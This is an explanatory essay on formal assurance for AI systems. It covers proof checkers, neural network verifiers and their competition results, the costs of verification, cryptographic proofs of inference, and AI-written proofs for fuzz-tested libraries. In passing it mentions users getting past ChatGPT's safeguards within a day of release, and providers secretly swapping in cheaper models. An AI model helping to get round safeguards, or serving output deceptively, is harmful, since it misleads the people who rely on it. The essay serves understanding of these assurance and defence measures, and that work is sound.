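# Who should pay for formal assurance of AI, and when it is worth the cost

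## What does a formal guarantee for an AI system promise?

Formal assurance is evidence for a claim about a system, based on a mathematical guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. Chip makers and builders of railway signalling have used it for decades. AI developers mostly run a model on many inputs instead, often with people trying to make it misbehave, and count the failures. A mathematical guarantee can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it requires computing time, engineering hours and scarce expertise. Whether it is worth paying for, and who should pay, depends on exactly what the buyer gets.

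### A specification, a proof and a checker

For example, a small program inside an infusion pump might receive a requested dose in whole milligrams and return the dose that the pump will deliver. If the request is 10 or less, the program returns it unchanged; otherwise it returns 10. A specification is the precise statement that a proof has to establish, including the assumed conditions of use. Here, the specification could be that for every whole number the program can receive, the returned dose is at most 10.

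A tester might run the program on a thousand requests and check the results. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so if an error in the code lets exactly one excessive dose through, a thousand random trials have roughly one chance in 4.3 million of finding it. A proof is based on the code itself. If the request is at most 10, the output equals the request and is also at most 10, and if the request is above 10, the output is 10. Every whole number falls under one of those two cases, so the proof covers every possible request. If the code had contained the error, the proof would have failed at the faulty line.

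Formal verification means proving, with a machine-checked argument, that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. Real proofs run to thousands of lines, which people are bad at reading. They therefore write the proof in a language such as Lean and run it through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker can be as small as a few hundred lines of human-written code, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper concludes that people need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the system. They do still need to understand the specification. Because the checker tests every step, an unreliable author, human or machine, can write the proof without weakening the result.

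The pump also shows the limits of the guarantee. The proof does not rule out harm from a nurse who thinks in micrograms, a patient for whom 8 milligrams is lethal, or a motor that delivers twice the dose the software commands. This is residual risk, the chance of failure that remains after the guarantee because the specification or its assumptions do not cover it. For this reason, *Singapore Consensus* (Dawn Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof answers only the first question.

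### Four things that can carry a guarantee

An AI product consists of a trained network, the procedure that produced it, ordinary software, and many individual runs. Each of these can have its own guarantee.

A trained network is a function from numbers to numbers, so one can state properties of it as of any other function. The best known is robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the output much. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness for a network $f$ at an input $a$ using two small distances, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Every input within $\epsilon$ of $a$ must produce an output within $\delta$ of $f(a)$. For an image classifier, this can mean that no faint alteration of the pixels causes it to label a pedestrian as road. Other properties are specific to the application. The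 oldest benchmark in this research, ACAS Xu, is a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It takes five measurements, including the distance and relative speed of an approaching plane, and returns one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the software specified nine properties, including that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer.

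A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a property by searching for an input that meets the stated conditions but produces a forbidden output. It either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time, as often happens on large networks. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the verifier works on a translated copy of the network, which sometimes uses exact real numbers where the running network rounds. The result applies to the running network only to the extent that the two agree.

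The software around a model controls who may query it, loads its weights and limits what it can access. Classical formal verification applies unchanged to this software, because people wrote the code line by line to do a definite job. *Lean*, a presentation on the proof language of that name, gives the example of Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for authorization policies. A typical specification for such a component is that no request gets through unless some policy permits it. A proof then covers every request and every set of policies, including those nobody has written yet, but it does not cover how the model answers a permitted request.

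A procedure can have a statistical guarantee built in. Conformal prediction is a method that wraps around any predictor: it measures the predictor's errors on held-out past cases and then returns a set of answers wide enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. It assumes that new cases resemble the old ones in a precise statistical sense. The 90% is also an average, so a minority of patients may fare much worse. Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure $M$. For any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

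$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.11, so we know without inspecting the network that it reveals very little about whether any one person's record was in its training data.

The remaining kind of guarantee concerns a single run of a model. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets text back but cannot see how it was produced. Liang Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists substitutions that would save a provider money, including a smaller model at busy times, lower-precision arithmetic, a truncated context and a reduced reasoning budget. A cryptographic proof of inference lets the customer detect them. In the scheme that *zkComposer* (2026) describes, the provider first fixes the model's weights in a commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of them. It then sends a proof with each reply, which the customer checks to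 confirm that the reply is the correct output of the committed model for that input. Neither the commitment nor the proof discloses the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, and mentions a routing service that swaps models to cut costs and an attacker who tampers with the text in transit. The proof establishes which model wrote the reply, and it would be equally valid if the reply contained instructions for making a poison.

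### Guaranteed safe AI

None of these guarantees covers what happens in the world after the output, which is what most people worry about. Dalrymple and colleagues, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a framework that would cover it, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Its world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and its safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model is needed because harm depends on outcomes. Without it, one can verify that a driving system brakes when its sensor reports an obstacle, but not that it avoids hitting people, which depends on the road surface and on what the people do.

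The paper argues against relying on tests alone, and its first example is ChatGPT. The developer evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The paper grants that tests can support an estimate of how often a system fails. A car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, since other drivers could start to behave more aggressively around such cars. On the paper's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, ordinary testing is at the lower levels, and a strong guarantee starts at level 8, where there is a bound on how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined.

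Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The system then stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps. They also reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them explicitly. That is true, but stating an assumption does not make it more accurate, and people dispute whether anyone can define "harm" precisely enough.

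The Singapore Consensus, which came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than a hundred participants from 11 countries, lists guaranteed safety by design among its research priorities. It states that, with current models and methods, these techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, will behave, although further work may change that. The committee that planned the document included supporters of the approach, among them three people who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Song and colleagues name AI-written code, the software scaffolding around a model and the measures that contain it as nearer targets for formal verification.

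Part of the difficulty lies in how developers build AI models. Engineers design an aircraft controller to a specification, whereas developers train a language model first and discover its capabilities afterwards. A supplier may also update the model outside the customer's control, and a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones. For these reasons, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The others include test results, expert judgement and operational data.

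### Which guarantees exist for large language models

Proofs of inference have only recently reached full scale. In July 2026, *zkComposer* reported that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model had generated in under a tenth of a second, a ratio of about 1,560. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms, still rated such proofs as requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. By November, FlashProve could prove runs of a model with about 400 billion parameters, at an overhead of 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved runs of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor in 41 to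 50 times the time of the run itself. The hardware and models differ too much for these ratios to show a clean trend.

These proofs come with many conditions, so anyone buying one should read the specification first. Both new systems prove a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, because the usual floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results from one machine setting to another. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider must therefore serve that version, or the proof concerns a model the customer did not use. FlashProve by default checks one token per proof. Anthropic proved the underlying protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out. Liang Song instead leaves the served model unchanged and proves a random sample of its computations. At the default settings, a provider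 could skip just under half of the work in a given category on every reply and still pass.

Guarantees about what a language model will say are much narrower. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers formal bounds on the probability of harmful output, and notes that existing verification techniques do not easily carry over to these models. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show how to get a bound for a single prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and hence to every possible reply. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and checks each finished one with a fixed rule, such as a toxicity classifier. If the finished replies that pass hold 60% of the probability and those that fail hold 25%, the true chance of an acceptable reply is between 60% and 75%, and checking more replies narrows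 that range.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran this method on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which took about two minutes per prompt. They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the probability went to acceptable replies, which allows up to one bad reply in ten. Of 300 adversarial prompts in the toxicity test, the 70-billion-parameter model was certifiably risky on 279 and safe on one, and 20 stayed undecided. Random sampling also let them conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test are risky for each of the five models. So far, the method has mostly certified prompts as risky rather than safe. It covers replies of at most 32 tokens, needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and carries over any mistakes the classifier makes.

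Developers can also train a language model with differential privacy and verify the software around it. But nobody has proved that a large language model will refuse every dangerous request, tell the truth, or stay harmless across all the prompts and tools it is given in use.

### Three terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a hospital buys a triage model that ranks patients badly, the harm to them appears in neither the developer's accounts nor the hospital's.

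Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people, each of whom either loses too little to act on or doesn't notice the loss. For example, a pricing model that overcharges ten million customers by two pounds each costs them twenty million pounds in total, but hardly anyone would go to court over two pounds.

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its supplier cannot easily withhold from those who do not pay, so private buyers fund too little of it. A freely published proof checker is a public good because any number of firms can run it, and each would rather another firm paid to write it.

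## What does it cost to prove something about a neural network?

A neural network verifier often runs out of time because each extra neuron can double the number of cases it has to examine. Researchers have found ways to avoid much of that growth, and checking a small aircraft controller now costs about a dollar in computing. Checking a large image classifier can cost tens of thousands of dollars and gives a much weaker result. Nobody can say what it would cost to check a frontier language model.

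### How the cases multiply

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. So it is either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear function of its inputs.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons, and an output $y$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

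The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. This is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, which is at most 1. A verifier has to prove it from the weights.

Interval propagation, the method that takes the least compute, pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since $x$ and $-x$ both lie between −1 and 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts their sum between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this proves nothing. The sum could only reach 2 if both neurons reached 1 together, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once. Methods that overestimate ranges in this way "can make stupid mistakes", according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), although they work well in practice.

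Both neurons here are undecided, meaning their input ranges include both positive and negative values, so either neuron could be on or off. The verifier can split on one of them and treat its two states separately. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $h_2$ is 0, so $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is below 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1, which completes the proof. The general procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits if the bound is too loose, and repeats.

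Now suppose the network has $k$ inputs, each with its own pair of neurons, and adds up all the results. The specification is that the total never exceeds $k + 0.5$. Each pair adds 2 to the verifier's bound, or 1 once the verifier has split it. If even one pair remains unsplit, the bound is at least $k + 1$, which is too loose. So the verifier has to make $k$ two-way splits, which produces $2^k$ cases. At a thousandth of a second per case, 20 pairs take 17 minutes, 30 pairs take 12 days and 40 pairs take 35 years.

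Better bounds avoid the explosion in this example. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is never more than $(x+1)/2$, and $h_2$ is never more than $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines cancels the $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without splitting, however many pairs there are. This method is called linear bound propagation, and the leading verifiers are built on it. But the lines are approximations. At $x = 0$ the first line gives 1/2, while the neuron outputs 0. In a deep network such gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and then the verifier has to split after all.

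Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one, or ruling one out, takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of many variables so that every clause, such as "A or not B or C", holds. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression

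$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - A - (1 - B) - C\bigr)$$

equals 1 when that clause holds and 0 when it fails. With one such neuron per clause, and a few more to exclude values between 0 and 1, some input produces the highest possible output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a method that is.

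That result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Even some of the puzzles are easy. The field's annual competition includes a hundred of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved them all in 2026.

### What verifiers solve in competition

The competition is the best public evidence on computing costs, because the organisers run every tool on rented machines of similar price. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended one. Teams could choose, for example, a machine with 64 virtual processors, or one with 32 virtual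 processors and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Time limits per query included 20 seconds for a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for image classifiers and 480 seconds for traffic-sign recognition. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, whose team is based at the University of Illinois, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%. It solved 1,082 of them by finding a counterexample. The sentence-classifier benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, accounted for 1,080 of the queries. Without that benchmark, the share solved falls to 92%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, the share was 65%.

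The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 94% of the queries, and the share it solved on CIFAR-100 rose to 80%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so building a near-leading verifier no longer has to take years. Several tools, including the top two, use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package whose licence can add to the price.

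Much of the work takes little computation. One entrant, SuperSimple, only searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It settled 46% of the 2026 queries. The difference between 46% and 94% comes largely from splitting and better bounds, which take most of the machine time.

Verification has become much faster, for example on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN took around two seconds on most queries.

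The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In both years α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But in 2026 it solved only 123 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, which their designers had simplified to make verification easier. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel vary, so most neurons stay either on or off, while the transformer queries let every pixel vary. Transformers also multiply computed values together and use other curved functions, which are harder to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU is.

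### Wrong proofs and doubtful counterexamples

Buyers have reason to check a verifier's answer. In 2025 the competition's organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because computers round numbers differently. They therefore scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

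The choice between exact scoring and scoring with a tolerance changed the results considerably. One benchmark consisted entirely of queries with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was probably a bug. The tool NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs on it and the tool CORA claimed 18, and both earned points for these under exact scoring. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's count of wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20, increases equal to the number of proofs each had claimed. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under exact scoring with 190 claimed proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of them turned out to be wrong and it came last.

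The tolerance creates its own difficulty, because a verifier may correctly prove the original property while a rival finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to mark a competitor's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

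A false proof can also escape notice because nobody finds the counterexample. On the 2026 transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted any of them, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark's designers had removed pictures for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they caution that the remaining ones may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere. The organisers' long-term aim is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for ordinary mathematics. Until then, a careful buyer should pay for and run at least two independent verifiers.

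### Cutting the network into pieces

In the example with $k$ pairs of neurons, a person would notice that the pairs don't interact and check each separately, which takes $2k$ cases instead of $2^k$. Compositional verification applies a similar idea to the layers of a network. The verifier cuts the network in two and chooses a range for the values that cross the cut. It then proves that the first part's outputs always stay within that range, and that the second part meets the specification for every value in it. If 30 undecided neurons divide evenly between the parts, the worst case falls from about a billion cases to about 65,000.

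If the range is too wide, it includes values that the first part never produces, and the second proof may fail as a result. If it is too narrow, the first proof fails. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) refines the ranges step by step and uses an existing verifier on each part. Checking the parts separately also uses less memory, and verifiers often fail on large networks because they run out of it. On 140 properties of seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many as leading verifiers did. The gain is large for networks that would otherwise not fit in memory, but the worst case within each part is still exponential.

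### Sampling instead of proof by cases

Randomised smoothing avoids the case analysis by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved that this majority answer cannot change within a certain distance of the original picture. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than a half, that distance is

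$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A user can only estimate $p$ from samples. If all of $n$ noisy copies get the same answer, then with 99.9% confidence $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. A thousand copies give $p \ge 0.9931$ and a radius of $2.46\sigma$. A hundred thousand give $p \ge 0.99993$ and a radius of $3.81\sigma$. So a hundred times the computing buys a radius about 55% larger, and only when every copy agrees. If the true share is 99%, the radius can never exceed $2.33\sigma$.

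At a thousand pictures per second, certifying one picture with 100,000 samples takes 100 seconds. That time grows in proportion to the time needed to run the network once, whatever its internal structure, so the method works on networks far too large for branch and bound. But the guarantee is modest. With $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the largest certifiable radius is 0.95. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 pixel values, would alter each value by less than one of the usual 255 brightness levels. Each certificate also has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The certificate applies to the majority vote, so the owner also has to run the network many times for every prediction in use.

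### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also use certified training to make a network quicker to verify, though this makes it less accurate. The training program computes bounds on how wrong the output could become if a picture changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to tighten those bounds as well as to reduce ordinary errors.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six such networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks trained in the ordinary way have exceeded 95% accuracy for years. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. For a second network, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. This network misclassifies more than four pictures in ten even without an attack, so few buyers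 would accept it just for the guarantee.

A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved robustness for a smaller share of pictures, 60.3%, because it ran out of time on 14.3% of them, compared with 6.6% for the first network. If every unresolved picture turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The wider network may be more robust, but its owner could not prove this within 1,000 seconds per picture. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, using 832 machine-hours without producing an answer.

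The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that, in theory, one can approximate any network with another that even interval propagation can verify. However, the known construction probably requires a network of exponential size.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A proof of inference covers only one run of the model on one input. The prover follows the computation that took place and shows that each step was correct. It doesn't have to search through cases, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the run.

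The overhead comes from translating the model's arithmetic into a form that a cryptographic proof can handle. Matrix multiplications translate fairly well, but operations such as square roots and exponentials don't, so in zkGPT the prover supplies the result and proves that it is consistent with the input. The prover also has to show that numbers stay within their permitted ranges. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), zkGPT could prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, with a proof of about 101 kilobytes. zkGPT did not yet handle long replies.

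At the current overheads of Sable and FlashProve, a provider that spends $1 generating replies would spend roughly another $41 to $95 proving all of them. Few customers would pay that for ordinary chat.

Proving only a random 1% of replies cuts the extra cost to between 41 and 95 cents per dollar. If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for one reply in ten, each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being both false and selected. The customer then has a 63% chance of catching the provider within 1,000 replies, and over 99% within 5,000. Sampling works only if the provider commits to each reply before it learns which ones it must prove. It can help deter routine substitution, but is much less useful to a customer who depends on a single important reply.

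### A worked bill

The computing cost of running a verifier is the number of queries times the time per query times the machine's hourly price. The table uses a price of $2.50 an hour for a machine with one graphics processor, and the totals scale in proportion to that price.

| System | Queries | Seconds each | Machine-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks | 186 | 8 | 0.4 | $1 |
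| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 10,000 | 30 | 83 | $208 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 50,000 | 1,200 | 16,667 | $41,667 |

Of the eight seconds for ACAS Xu, about two are spent on the proof and almost six on starting the program. If every query ran to its 116-second limit, the total would be about six hours, or $15. For TinyImageNet, 30 seconds is typical of the harder proofs that α,β-CROWN completed in 2026, and 10,000 is the number of test pictures. The VGG-16 row uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and the average time limit in the competition, which allowed six hours for 18 queries. The result is the owner's cost if every query used its full time limit, though some would probably need more time. Randomised smoothing at 100 seconds per picture would cost about $3,500 for the same pictures, but it would give the different and weaker guarantee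 described above.

The rows also differ in what the money buys. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and each query covers a whole region of flight situations, so the dollar buys a complete answer about the stated properties. An image network has thousands of inputs, so each query covers only tiny changes to one photograph. After spending $41,667, the owner still has no guarantee about the next photograph the camera takes.

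### Why the sum breaks down for a language model

For a frontier language model, only the hourly price is known. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of a thousand tokens each, so checking them one by one is impossible. Checking only prompts similar to a set of samples doesn't help much either, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

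The seconds per query are just as uncertain. A model with 400 billion parameters is about five million times as large as the transformers on which the best verifier failed 77 of 200 queries. Running times can't be scaled up by the same factor, because they depend on the number of splits and can grow exponentially. There is also no precise property to check, as nobody has written a specification of "harmful reply" that covers all prompts. Running time can be estimated for the bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues computed for single prompts. At two minutes each, a thousand prompts take 33 machine-hours, and the results don't apply to any other prompt.

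Checking a small filter in front of the model is affordable. The competition's sentence-classifier benchmark includes networks that recognise medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The 1,080 queries take at most six hours, or $15. In 2026 the top two tools settled all of them and found counterexamples in 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, but they show that the classifiers did not meet their specification. Even a successful proof would cover only the boxes, and a new paraphrase can fall outside them.

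### What recurs when the model is retrained

A proof covers only the weights that were checked, so the owner has to run every query again after retraining, even if the new version behaves almost identically. For the TinyImageNet classifier, weekly retraining would raise the computing bill from $208 to about $10,800 a year. For the ACAS Xu networks, the yearly bill would be about $50.

Some of the earlier work can be reused. The specification stays the same unless the intended use changes, and so do the programs that translate the network for the verifier. Old counterexamples make good first tests, because running the new network on them takes almost no time and a single failure makes a proof attempt unnecessary. The verifier can also begin with the splits that worked on the old weights, although this helps less the more the weights have changed.

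The alternatives also have recurring costs. Randomised smoothing needs a new set of samples for every certified picture. Certified training has to be repeated whenever the model is retrained, and each run may change both the accuracy and the share of provable pictures. With cryptographic proofs of inference, the provider has to prepare the weights of each new version and publish a commitment to them. Proving each reply adds a further cost, whether or not the model changes.

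## What does it cost to prove the software around a model, and how far has AI cut the bill?

In 2009, proving one line of an operating system's code correct took about half a day of specialist work. Language models can now write such proofs, and a line of proof probably costs hundreds of times less. The saving applies to ordinary software, including the programs that control what a model may read, run and send, but not to the trained network.

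### Why a proof takes more work than the code

Suppose a program reads a name in quotation marks from a file. It copies the characters one at a time into a 64-byte area of memory until it reaches the closing mark. If the name is longer than 64 characters and the program doesn't check the length, it writes past the end of the area and overwrites whatever is stored there. Attackers can use such errors to take over a program.

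Ruling out the error requires proving that every copy lands inside the area. Because the file can be any length, the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after each pass, instead of checking the copies one by one. If $i$ is the number of characters copied so far, a suitable invariant is $0 \le i \le 64$. It is true at the start, when $i = 0$. If the code stops copying once $i$ reaches 64, every copy starts with $i$ at 63 or less and ends with $i$ at 64 or less, so the invariant stays true.

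If the programmer forgot the check, the second step of the proof fails at $i = 64$, which points to a 65-character name as an input that triggers the bug. Proof attempts therefore find bugs as well as rule them out. But a large program has thousands of loops and data structures whose invariants depend on one another, and specialists spend much of their time finding a set that works together.

### The price before AI

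The best-known measurement comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that controls the hardware and decides which programs may use which memory. As of 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving it correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). That comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. If a specialist costs $1,000 a day, the proof costs about $500 per line of code, or $4.4 million for the kernel.

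The ratio of proof length to code length varies between projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, at eight times the length of the compiler. Line counts are a crude measure, because one line in one proof language can express what takes ten in another.

In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that formally verifying seL4 was cheaper than full certification by traditional high-assurance methods, but about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering of embedded systems. So even before AI, a proof could save money for a buyer who needed the highest grade of assurance anyway.

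The first proof about a system is the most expensive. The original seL4 proof showed that the kernel's C code follows an abstract description of how the kernel should behave. The team could then prove security properties about the description, which was much faster than proving them about the code, and the results also held for the code. By 2017 the proofs ran to more than 600,000 lines and covered the compiled binary, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The team had also made the kernel general enough for customers to configure it for many uses without a new proof, which spreads the original cost over all those uses.

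### Kleppmann's prediction

Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He reasoned that for most systems, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expected language models to make proofs far cheaper and also more useful, since AI writes code faster than people can review it and a proof could replace the review.

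The argument depends on the proof checker, which lets an unreliable model keep trying until a proof passes. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a valid proof is $c/p$. At $2 an attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $40, for an average of twenty attempts. An unreliable model is therefore affordable as long as attempts are cheap and the checker can identify a valid proof. With ordinary code, a person would have to work out which of the twenty attempts was right. The method fails if the statement is false or too hard for the model, because $p$ is then zero and the retries never end.

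When Kleppmann wrote this, a specialist still had to guide the model, and full automation seemed a few years away. He expected writing the specification to become the hard part, and thought habit would soon limit adoption more than technology would.

### How fuzz tests became theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, tried using AI to verify software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are code that other programs reuse, for instance to open an image or unpack an archive.

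The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. In a fuzz test, a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs, feeds them to a library and checks for crashes. Someone must first write an entry point, a short piece of code that passes any string of bytes to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the entry point might parse the bytes as JSON and print the result back out.

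An entry point is already most of a specification, because it fixes the code to run and the inputs to allow. The tester's question is whether any of the inputs tried so far causes a crash. To turn the test into a theorem, one asks the same about every input. For a compiled program $P$ containing an entry point, the theorem has the form

$$\text{for every byte string } x \text{ shorter than 64 MB, } P \text{ run on } x \text{ exits normally.}$$

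According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code. For example, the JSON entry point could assert that parsing the printed text again gives the same data. The theorem would then be stronger, because it would cover part of what the library is supposed to do as well as the absence of crashes.

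As with the infusion pump, random trials can miss a rare error. Good fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those, rather than guessing blindly. But if a bug appears only when eight particular bytes hold one exact value, blind guessing at a million tries a second would take more than half a million years on average to find it. Anthropic says that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

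Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports a total of 180 million lines of proof, 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof. The average entry point has about 750,000 lines of proof, nearly four times as many as the proof of the whole seL4 kernel. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person per year, specialists would have needed 18,000 person-years to write the proofs.

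That figure exaggerates the saving, because the two sets of proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is meant to do. Most no-crash theorems don't show that the library gives the right answer, so a JSON reader that turned every 7 into an 8 could pass. Proofs about machine instructions also tend to be longer than proofs about C code, since one line of C becomes several instructions. And specialists try to keep proofs short because they have to maintain them, which is less of a concern when a model writes the proofs.

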